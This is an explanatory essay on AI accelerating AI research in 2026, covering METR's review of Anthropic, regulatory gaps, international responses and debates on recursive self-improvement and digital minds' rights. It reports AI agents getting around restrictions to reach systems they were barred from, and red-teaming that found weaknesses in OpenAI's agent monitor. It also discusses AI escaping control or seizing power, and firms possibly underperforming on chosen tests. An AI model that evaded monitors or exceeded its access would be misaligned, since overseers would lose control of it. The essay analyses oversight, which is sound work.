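Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's newest internal models. From public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A government that tested only released models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

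All these numbers come from well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. METR couldn't say how far the results apply to messier work. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Chan and Huamani (2026) also reported, in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's concern that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was.

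METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that guess, Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled with AI's help but would have risen by only 20% without it, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

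The 80% is the weakest of METR's main figures, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same kind of training a year later. This would also help explain why the increase across all developers is only 1.4-fold, since OpenAI's earlier jump had already raised the baseline METR used to measure recent progress.

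METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about the pace in October 2026, based on evidence that outsiders can't check. The next year of scores should help settle what caused the acceleration. The pace should stay near double if the cause was better training methods, but keep rising if the main cause is AI research assistants, because the assistants will improve.

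### What a doubling implies

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better software and larger training runs. Because training runs were growing no faster than before, software had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

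Better software in turn requires researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must become four times as productive for software to improve twice as fast, and nine times as productive for it to improve three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra settled on a gain of about tenfold, while Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelvefold.

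The required gain depends heavily on the assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share of research spending at about a third, which would make the required gain between 8-fold and 27-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A team that feels ten times as fast may therefore be working at a company whose models improve only twice as fast.

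Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered METR's findings strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The findings rule out the view that a shortage of experiments makes extra research labour nearly useless, because labour had already roughly doubled the pace. But a shortage could still take effect later, if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of chips. Davidson had always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument, and he concluded that it "still could go either way".

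### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August, the company published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two. According to the paper, the company thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

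METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, and said the public report understated the acceleration.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 filing, dated November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic could say this without endorsing METR's estimate because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

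A threshold that covers expected progress is sensible, because waiting for proof would mean acting too late. But the decision then depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders cannot check if the company keeps it private. The difference between the two versions of the August report shows how much this matters when the figure is close to the threshold.

### Who decides what the public learns

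Anthropic could redact anything in METR's assessment that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

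That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help every competitor speed up too. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and it doesn't obviously justify everything Anthropic held back. In September, Anthropic had published how it split its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July. METR had planned to check that split, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

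METR also depends on companies to invite it back, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access. One member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment at all, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

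Companies could publish some useful indicators without revealing how their research works. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff, which should rise as AI replaces researchers. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest users used $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, AI made up 23% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 78% for the heaviest users. Another indicator is how researchers spend their time. If they move from writing code to checking it, review is probably becoming the bottleneck. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covers both indicators and tracks OpenAI's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index.

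It would also help to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research. If it doesn't, models will gain capabilities faster than researchers learn to control them, even if both kinds of research accelerate. Shares of computing power are a poor measure of this because, as Anthropic pointed out, safety research often needs less of it. Comparing how much faster each kind of project now finishes would be more informative.

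Oversight is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses what they do wrong. Finding out which requires attacking the monitor, as METR and the research group Redwood Research did at OpenAI over three weeks. They found vulnerabilities in the system that watched OpenAI's internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

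## How governments and companies took up the question in 2026

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on September 28, 2026, Chan and colleagues asked governments to stop letting companies choose whether to allow such studies. The paper estimates how quickly AI progress could accelerate and advises policymakers on how to respond.

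Its 22 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. The others include Davidson and Eth, who had studied the feedback loop for Forethought; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, opened with the company names.

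Pachocki and Clark can see internal evidence that outsiders can't, which makes the paper harder to dismiss as speculation. Pachocki's company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so he was asking for oversight of his own project. But the paper doesn't commit its authors' employers to anything, and companies that sell AI benefit when people believe it is about to become extremely powerful.

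### Visibility, constraint and adaptation

The first of the paper's three priorities is visibility into how much AI research companies have automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report three kinds of information to governments and outside auditors:

- How they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which would help to estimate whether an explosion is likely.
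- What share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly algorithms are improving, which would help to detect the start of one.
- How they decide to give AI a larger role in research, how they oversee it and what has gone wrong.

Independent evaluators could also test AI systems before a company starts using them internally, or auditors could work inside the company, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already do at power plants. Anthropic dropped a check of its computing power halfway through METR's assessment. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on finishing the check.

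The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could let companies expand automated research only if the companies monitor it well enough, or require them to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also work out with data centre operators how to pause a particular research job in an emergency. The paper also considers limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. GovAI calls this a speed limit in its summary of the work by Chan and colleagues.

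A speed limit on AI progress would require a reliable way to measure its pace. METR analysed Anthropic's test scores in different reasonable ways and got results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Under a law that capped the growth of AI capabilities at twice the earlier pace, the company could therefore have been well within the limit or far above it. A government would have to choose the tests and the method of calculation beforehand, and companies would then have a reason to do badly on those tests.

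Chan and colleagues also want governments to reduce the risk of war. Countries could share reports of incidents, negotiate limits on destabilising AI and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They should also consider making clear whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated research, an idea drawn partly from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

The third priority, adaptation, includes emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. Governments would learn to use AI safely in their own work and pay for better defences against engineered diseases. They could preserve checks on power by buying AI tools that help legislatures and courts watch the executive, and by requiring AI to follow the law. Citizens would get access to AI that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI. Such safeguards can take years to set up, so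 work on them has to start before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the power to slow research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. That would help bring about an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company, which nonplus ranks as one of the two most likely routes to concentrated power. Publishing the criteria for a slowdown and letting courts review each decision would make favouritism harder, but the paper doesn't go into that much detail. It presents nearly all its measures as things policymakers should consider, which probably made it easier for 22 people to agree but gives ministers little help deciding what to do first.

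### Gaps in the reporting laws

Some binding rules already applied to AI that companies use only internally. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted its RAISE Act that December. The duties the EU places on makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, along with a code of practice that explains how companies can meet them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared how these rules treat internal systems.

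| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover AI used only inside a company? | Yes, but it doesn't define the "extensive" use that calls for a review | The same, for models with some connection to New York | Unsettled |
| What do regulators regularly receive? | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
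| How soon must companies report serious incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | The code requires reports throughout a model's life |
| What else helps regulators? | Protection for some whistleblowers | A register of developers | The power to request more documents |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Kwon and Casper found three kinds of gap, including unclear coverage and assessments made at fixed points while internal systems change all the time. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on internal code and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model could be far more capable, but the company would have nothing new to disclose if it had judged each change too small to count. Quarterly reports are also infrequent compared with the pace of recent changes. The share of Anthropic's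 research work that Claude led rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August, less than two reporting periods.

The third gap is that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Users, journalists and researchers notice problems with released models, but not with internal ones. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and models, but they would need to know which developer to ask. The bill's penalty is a ban on release, so a company could use a powerful system internally for years without consequences.

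It is still unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers systems that companies use only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the law can reasonably cover them, because it applies to AI that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". But nobody knows how regulators will interpret those words if, for instance, an American company's researchers use a system only in California. The law exempts AI made solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think a system that speeds up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify for that exemption.

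Whether the law covers internal models matters because the European code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that signed the code must test their internal models for this ability if the law covers them. Otherwise, Europe's rules could miss the systems most likely to have it. The delay before release can also be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

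### What national leaders agreed to

National leaders mostly issued statements. On September 21, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were among the countries. The call has three parts:

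- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

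The proposed institution resembles the weaker ones that Dafoe sketched in 2018. It could set standards and help check compliance, but sanctions don't appear in the text. The call also doesn't cover AI that does AI research, and its provision for testing before deployment might not apply to systems that never leave the company. In that respect it is closer to the frontier regulation of 2023 than to the work of Chan and colleagues.

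By the next day the number of signatory countries had risen to 21. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories therefore have little direct authority over the leading developers. The Netherlands has some indirect power because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch, though the call doesn't propose using that power.

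Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency. In October, the government's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which recognised that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. But the institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements and would work with companies on voluntary standards.

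The United States government intervened more in practice than its stated policy called for. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. But the same month, a binding export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", argued that these interventions amounted to licensing.

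The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies unequally, the abuse that Chan and colleagues worried about. The framework also deals with access before release, so it doesn't obviously let officials see how a company uses an unreleased model in its own research.

Progress between the United States and China was mostly verbal. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans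 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty, because each government could use it to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. The talks produced no limit on automated research and no way to check compliance with one.

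That November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not policy, but it makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Those standards could cover AI before its release, if China writes them that way.

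### Pauses and new reviews at AI companies

Company leaders asked for more regulation in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the American government's role. On September 23, the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei told the meeting that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

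Companies also changed some of their practices, partly because of incidents in which AI agents got around restrictions and reached systems they were not supposed to use. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. After another incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

"Managing frontier AI risk", published in November, described OpenAI's new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models constantly test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

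OpenAI's review before its staff use a model creates a checkpoint that the state laws define only vaguely. But the company carries out the review itself and can change the rules, and a model can do a great deal during the research stage. The pauses show that a leading company will stop for a week or two when it sees a specific problem, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for months while its competitors kept going.

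In its June documentation for its newest models, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had made Claude less effective at helping other developers build frontier language models, including with the design of AI chips, because recent models could speed up their own development. A blog post that Willison linked to complained that users would never know when Claude's help was being limited.

This measure might slow reckless developers, but not Anthropic, whose staff can still use Claude to build its successors. This arrangement is a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe. A regulator could require the same limits inside the company, or give outside auditors access to the unrestricted system.

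Companies might also keep whole models to themselves. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Rules that apply only at release would also not cover the most capable systems if companies kept them internal.

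### Whether to limit self-improvement now

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, made the strongest demand. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made a similar appeal.

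Brakel welcomed proposals by Amodei and Altman to place inspectors inside AI companies, but insisted that governments must not give the companies a liability shield in return. This condition is sensible because a company could otherwise use an inspector's approval as a defence after an accident. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

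An immediate limit on using AI for AI research would have to specify which uses it forbids. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work, so a ban on any AI help would have stopped nearly all of it. No work was fully automated, so a ban on research done without people would have changed nothing. A useful limit would have to fall between these two, and companies would dispute every borderline task.

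In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced a project on managing the risks from recursive self-improvement, with a grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as a partner (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The institute acknowledged that nobody had agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* plans to develop risk thresholds, procedures for raising the alarm and guidance for developers.

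The Future of Life Institute called for immediate limits seven weeks after its partner said the thresholds didn't exist. The two positions are compatible if governments start with a rough limit and refine it later. That would be reasonable if an intelligence explosion might begin within months, because working out a precise threshold could take longer. However, a rough limit would probably stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

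Even the definition of recursive self-improvement is in dispute. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, explains that people often use the term for full automation, with no human intervention. On that definition, it hasn't happened yet. The Institute for Security and Technology applies the term to any AI that makes itself more capable and uses the improved version to make further improvements, which it sees already emerging in AI companies.

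Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that rapid progress on work a computer can check doesn't imply progress at choosing research questions or noticing when an approach has failed. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents were good at engineering but couldn't choose hypotheses well or abandon approaches that had obviously failed. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own speaker and producing noise.

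If the concept is as muddled as Salvaggio suggests, a law that restricted "recursive self-improvement" would be hard to enforce. But a legislature could avoid the term and write rules that companies could follow without settling what the "self" is. For example, it could require a named person to approve any large training run that an AI system proposes, or make companies report the share of research that AI leads.

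The experiment also doesn't show that acceleration is harmless. METR estimated that AI had helped double Anthropic's pace while people still made the most important decisions. Agents with poor judgement can speed up research if good researchers direct them. But human approval can become a bottleneck, as code review did at Anthropic. Someone who has to approve hundreds of proposals a day will stop reading them carefully, so a rule requiring human approval would need to apply to a small number of large decisions.

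### How much the research influenced policy

Earlier research clearly influenced the paper by Chan and colleagues. It cites Plan A, the report on AI-enabled coups, the work on law-following AI and several economic models of the feedback loop, and Davidson and Eth helped write it. There is much less evidence that the paper influenced official decisions.

The paper's publication could not have prompted the heads of state's call, which came out a week earlier, or the California and New York laws, which passed in 2025. Amodei and Altman had also proposed inspectors by the time Chan and colleagues recommended auditors inside companies. People may have shared drafts or discussed the ideas earlier, especially since Clark and Pachocki work for Amodei's and Altman's companies, but there is no public record of that.

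Officials had also taken an interest before most of the recent research appeared. Pistillo notes that in October 2024, President Biden told the Commerce Department to focus on testing AI models for several capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies covered risks from AI that improves AI.

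The leaders' call gives two reasons for acting: AI systems had recently circumvented safeguards, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage it. The second reason acknowledges researchers' warnings but doesn't identify any of their work. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion isn't better evidence that recent research influenced governments, because the idea has been in circulation since 1965.

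Most likely, the incidents and the companies' own figures made leaders pay attention, and researchers had proposals ready when they did. A draft law that copied a specific proposal, or an official's account of where an idea came from, would be stronger evidence that the research influenced them. The proposals against coups would be the easiest to trace, because few other people were making them, but the leaders' call contains none of them.

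## Which early themes returned, which changed and which remain neglected

Few other people were proposing ways to prevent coups in 2026, but the worry was old. In 2018 Dafoe named "robust totalitarianism" as one of four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. The others were war between great powers, misaligned superintelligence, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value.

An early theme counts as recovered if researchers now ask the same question in much the same terms, reframed if the actor or the mechanism has changed, and neglected if it has few works and no lasting research programme. These labels cover only research on the transition to AGI, so they leave out work on neighbouring questions, by development economists and space lawyers for instance, that doesn't assume AI will soon replace most workers.

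Three recent agendas can be compared with Dafoe's nine headings. The first is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The second closes *Better Futures*, MacAskill's (2025) essay series on how to improve the future if humanity survives. The third is *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. The request covered twelve areas and closed on July 2, 2026.

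| Theme | Early work | Recent work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | Good, Bostrom, Dafoe | Davidson, Chan and colleagues | Recovered |
| State control of AI research | Dafoe | Hadshar and Davidson | Recovered |
| International control and verification | Dafoe | Scher and colleagues, Plan A | Recovered |
| A single dominant actor | Bostrom | Davidson and colleagues, nonplus | Reframed |
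| Races | Armstrong and colleagues | *AI 2027*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Reframed |
| Structural risk | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Kulveit and colleagues | Reframed |
| Sharing gains within rich countries | Dafoe, the Windfall Clause | Trammell and Patel | Recovered |
| Sharing gains with poorer countries | Bostrom and colleagues | Clauses in larger plans | Neglected |
| Good institutions and futures | Dafoe | MacAskill | Reframed |
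| Legal rights of digital minds | Bostrom and colleagues | MacAskill | Reframed |
| Votes for digital minds | Bostrom and colleagues | A clause in Forethought's coalition plan | Neglected |
| Space resources and launch capacity | No heading in 2018 | Forethought | New, and neglected |

Priorities changed most on domestic politics. Dafoe thought questions about forms of government, inequality and public opinion were "generally less relevant to short timelines", meaning AGI within ten years. By 2025, the people who expected AGI soonest were among those most worried about who would control their own government.

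Longview's call has no separate heading for public opinion, although pollsters study it. Dafoe wanted researchers to anticipate sudden shifts in opinion, and cited Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress and President Eisenhower played down the launch, but public alarm changed the country's technology policy within months. A similar alarm about AI could force a government to act before it had a plan.

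### The contested verdicts

Research on rapid progress has returned in a narrower form. Dafoe listed several routes to a sudden jump, and recent work concentrates on one of them, the feedback loop from automated AI research. It pays less attention to a hardware overhang, in which better algorithms suddenly make existing chips far more useful.

An idea similar to an overhang reappeared in November 2026 in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. James Tillman argued there that early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more computing power on a task than they had in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point. A company might therefore find it worthwhile to use 10,000 times as much on one important problem, such as finding a better training algorithm. Testers would also find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities, since a model that fails a test run with little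 computing power might pass one run with much more.

The theme of a single dominant actor has changed in both the actor and the mechanism, though this is less clear-cut because Dafoe had already warned about dictators with autonomous weapons. Bostrom's main fear in 2014 was an AI that nobody could control, while the coup report is mostly about people with obedient AI.

Races are still a central worry, but researchers now mostly discuss them through scenarios and policy arguments. Formal modelling continued after Armstrong and colleagues. GovAI's profile page for Allan Dafoe lists a web app that lets users explore how competition affects the trade-off between safety and performance. The plans of 2025 and 2026 make little use of such models, even where their advice depends on how competition affects safety. MacAskill, for example, suggests giving one country or coalition a large lead so that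 it can slow down, but Dafoe left open in 2018 whether a large lead makes a race safer.

MacAskill also compares the United States and China to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who gain by cheating in any one round but do better over many rounds if both cooperate. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a lone cheat gets 5. If the victim would retaliate in every later round, a player does better by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is above one half. MacAskill expects spies to notice cheating quickly, which would help sustain cooperation. But if cheating once could bring a decisive strategic advantage, there might be no next round, and the comparison would fail.

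Gradual disempowerment descends from two early ideas. One is the railway example of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in which technology changed the incentives of leaders who remained in charge. The other is "value erosion from competition", the last of Dafoe's four catastrophes, in which each actor must repeatedly choose between what it ultimately wants and what keeps it competitive. This second idea is closer to gradual disempowerment. The theme counts as reframed because Kulveit and colleagues added a mechanism that neither idea contained, which is that institutions treat people well partly because they need people.

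The sharing of wealth is an early theme that returned without being reframed, even though the Windfall Clause relied on voluntary pledges and recent writers prefer taxes and public ownership. Dafoe had already connected AI to a falling labour share, and asked whether capital would flee to low-tax countries and whether governments could enforce a global tax. Trammell and Patel took up the same questions with better economics, and recommended the global tax.

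Poorer countries have fared worse in recent plans. Bostrom and colleagues began from fairness, but in these plans, sharing with outsiders is mainly a way to stop them from racing, stealing models or bombing data centres. Forethought's proposed coalition would reserve 10% of its shares for other countries that cooperate. Its nine founders have about 9% of the world's people. If the founders kept the remaining 90% and every other country cooperated, a person in a founding country would have a claim nearly 90 times as large as a person elsewhere. A country too weak to threaten the project would also have little bargaining power under any plan that shares wealth for strategic reasons.

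### *Better Futures* and its critics

Dafoe wanted ideal governance to do more than prevent disaster. He hoped for institutions that could resist both dictators and oppressive majorities. He also hoped for a simple, appealing picture of the benefits of cooperation, which might persuade rivals that relative gains weren't worth fighting over. MacAskill's series, which includes two essays co-written with Moorhouse, is the most sustained recent attempt at part of this.

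It separates the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe from the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and the future would then be worth 10% of the best people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

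That ratio compares two things nobody can do, so it is more useful to compare partial successes. On the same numbers, removing a tenth of the risk of catastrophe is worth as much as closing 0.28% of the gap between the expected future and the best one. That is a small share of the gap, but nobody knows how to tell whether a policy has closed it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. In a reply to a reader, he called the work exploratory and said it was still unclear how much anyone could achieve.

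MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gap to be large because one serious moral mistake could waste most of the future's value. For example, people could live in great comfort and freedom in a society that was wrong about how to treat digital minds. They suggest treating the future's value as a product of many factors, so that a future scoring 80% on each of ten factors has only 11% of the maximum value.

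*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a mostly sympathetic review, objects that each factor in this model lies between zero and one, so the model can't represent a future worse than nothing. A future in which civilisation spread suffering animals through space, or abused digital minds on a vast scale, would plausibly be worse than nothing, and increasing humanity's power could then do harm. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse answered a similar complaint by saying that he and MacAskill had left out terrible futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unlikely or unimportant.

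The omission affects some of the advice more than the rest. Delaying irreversible decisions makes sense whether the main danger is a wasted future or a terrible one, but helping humanity expand is a good idea only if the result is likely to be good.

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could find its own way to a very good outcome, rather than for a particular ideal society. He thinks people know so little about the best futures that committing to one now would be a great mistake. Viatopia would probably keep many possible futures open, with a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful decision-making. This partly answers Dafoe's question about principles that could "learn with us". It is less useful for Dafoe's other purpose, because a government deciding whether to give up a lead in AI will want to know what it gets in return.

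In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, criticises a mathematical theory of value that MacAskill designed to fit moral intuitions. It compares his approach to what the philosopher Karl Popper called historicism, the belief that some intellectual operation can settle questions that the people involved have to work out for themselves. This is a fair warning about calculations like the one above, but it applies less to viatopia, which leaves those questions to future people.

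A reader in the discussion thread instead pictured society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The crew will probably never reach the best island, so the reader suggested improving the ship and heading for somewhere good and safe. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would recommend much the same actions, such as preventing concentrated power. The reader replied, citing the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best destination. A compromise between the United States and China might be an example, if it brought peace but permanently fixed a mediocre division of power.

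For cases like that, MacAskill proposes commitments, laws and institutions that end unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as a model, began with interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. During an intelligence explosion, a fixed number of years would be a poor way to decide when a law should expire. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a 20-year law would last through two centuries of progress at today's pace. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. He also concedes that factions might spend enormous resources fighting over each renewal.

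He also wants AI systems to have good values of their own, as well as to accept human correction. Such systems would give leaders better advice, and an AI that escaped control might treat people less badly if it cared about them somewhat. He admits that the second benefit is limited, because a developer who lost control of an AI would probably have failed to give it good values too.

One participant in the discussion thread doubted that AI would be a good moral adviser by default. Training works best with quick, clear feedback, which philosophy and long-term strategy lack, so AI might get better at persuading people than at being right. The participant therefore wanted to pause AI development now and work on the problem. Another replied that a pause could do perhaps ten times as much good once AI could help. This argument for waiting depends on AI being good at the kind of reasoning in dispute.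 Both accepted that an early pause might make later ones easier, though the second worried that it would make them harder if nothing useful came of it.

### Rights and votes for digital minds

Bostrom and colleagues asked in 2018 how a democracy should treat AI systems that deserve moral consideration and can copy themselves. Some researchers and funders now specialize in whether AI can be conscious or suffer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting legal work early, because laws and institutions for digital minds would have to be designed almost from nothing.

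The argument for giving AI systems legal rights has changed more than the question of whether they should have them. MacAskill distinguishes welfare rights, which would require people to treat AI systems well, from economic rights, which would let AI systems own themselves and charge for their work. Granting either kind might be a moral duty if AI systems have interests, and could also protect people, since an AI with something to lose has less reason to seize power. He cites *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, for the idea that economic rights could make people safer whether or not AI has moral status. Having to pay AI systems for research would also slow an intelligence explosion a little.

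Despite these safety benefits, advocates of AI rights still need to address the fear of gradual disempowerment. Davidson's reply to that fear was that humans would own everything, but AI systems that keep their wages can accumulate capital. Taxes and competition might keep AI wealth small, but the AI systems would then have less to lose, which would weaken these benefits. MacAskill also notes that a country that granted such rights alone would put its companies at a disadvantage, and other countries would find it hard to verify that everyone was complying.

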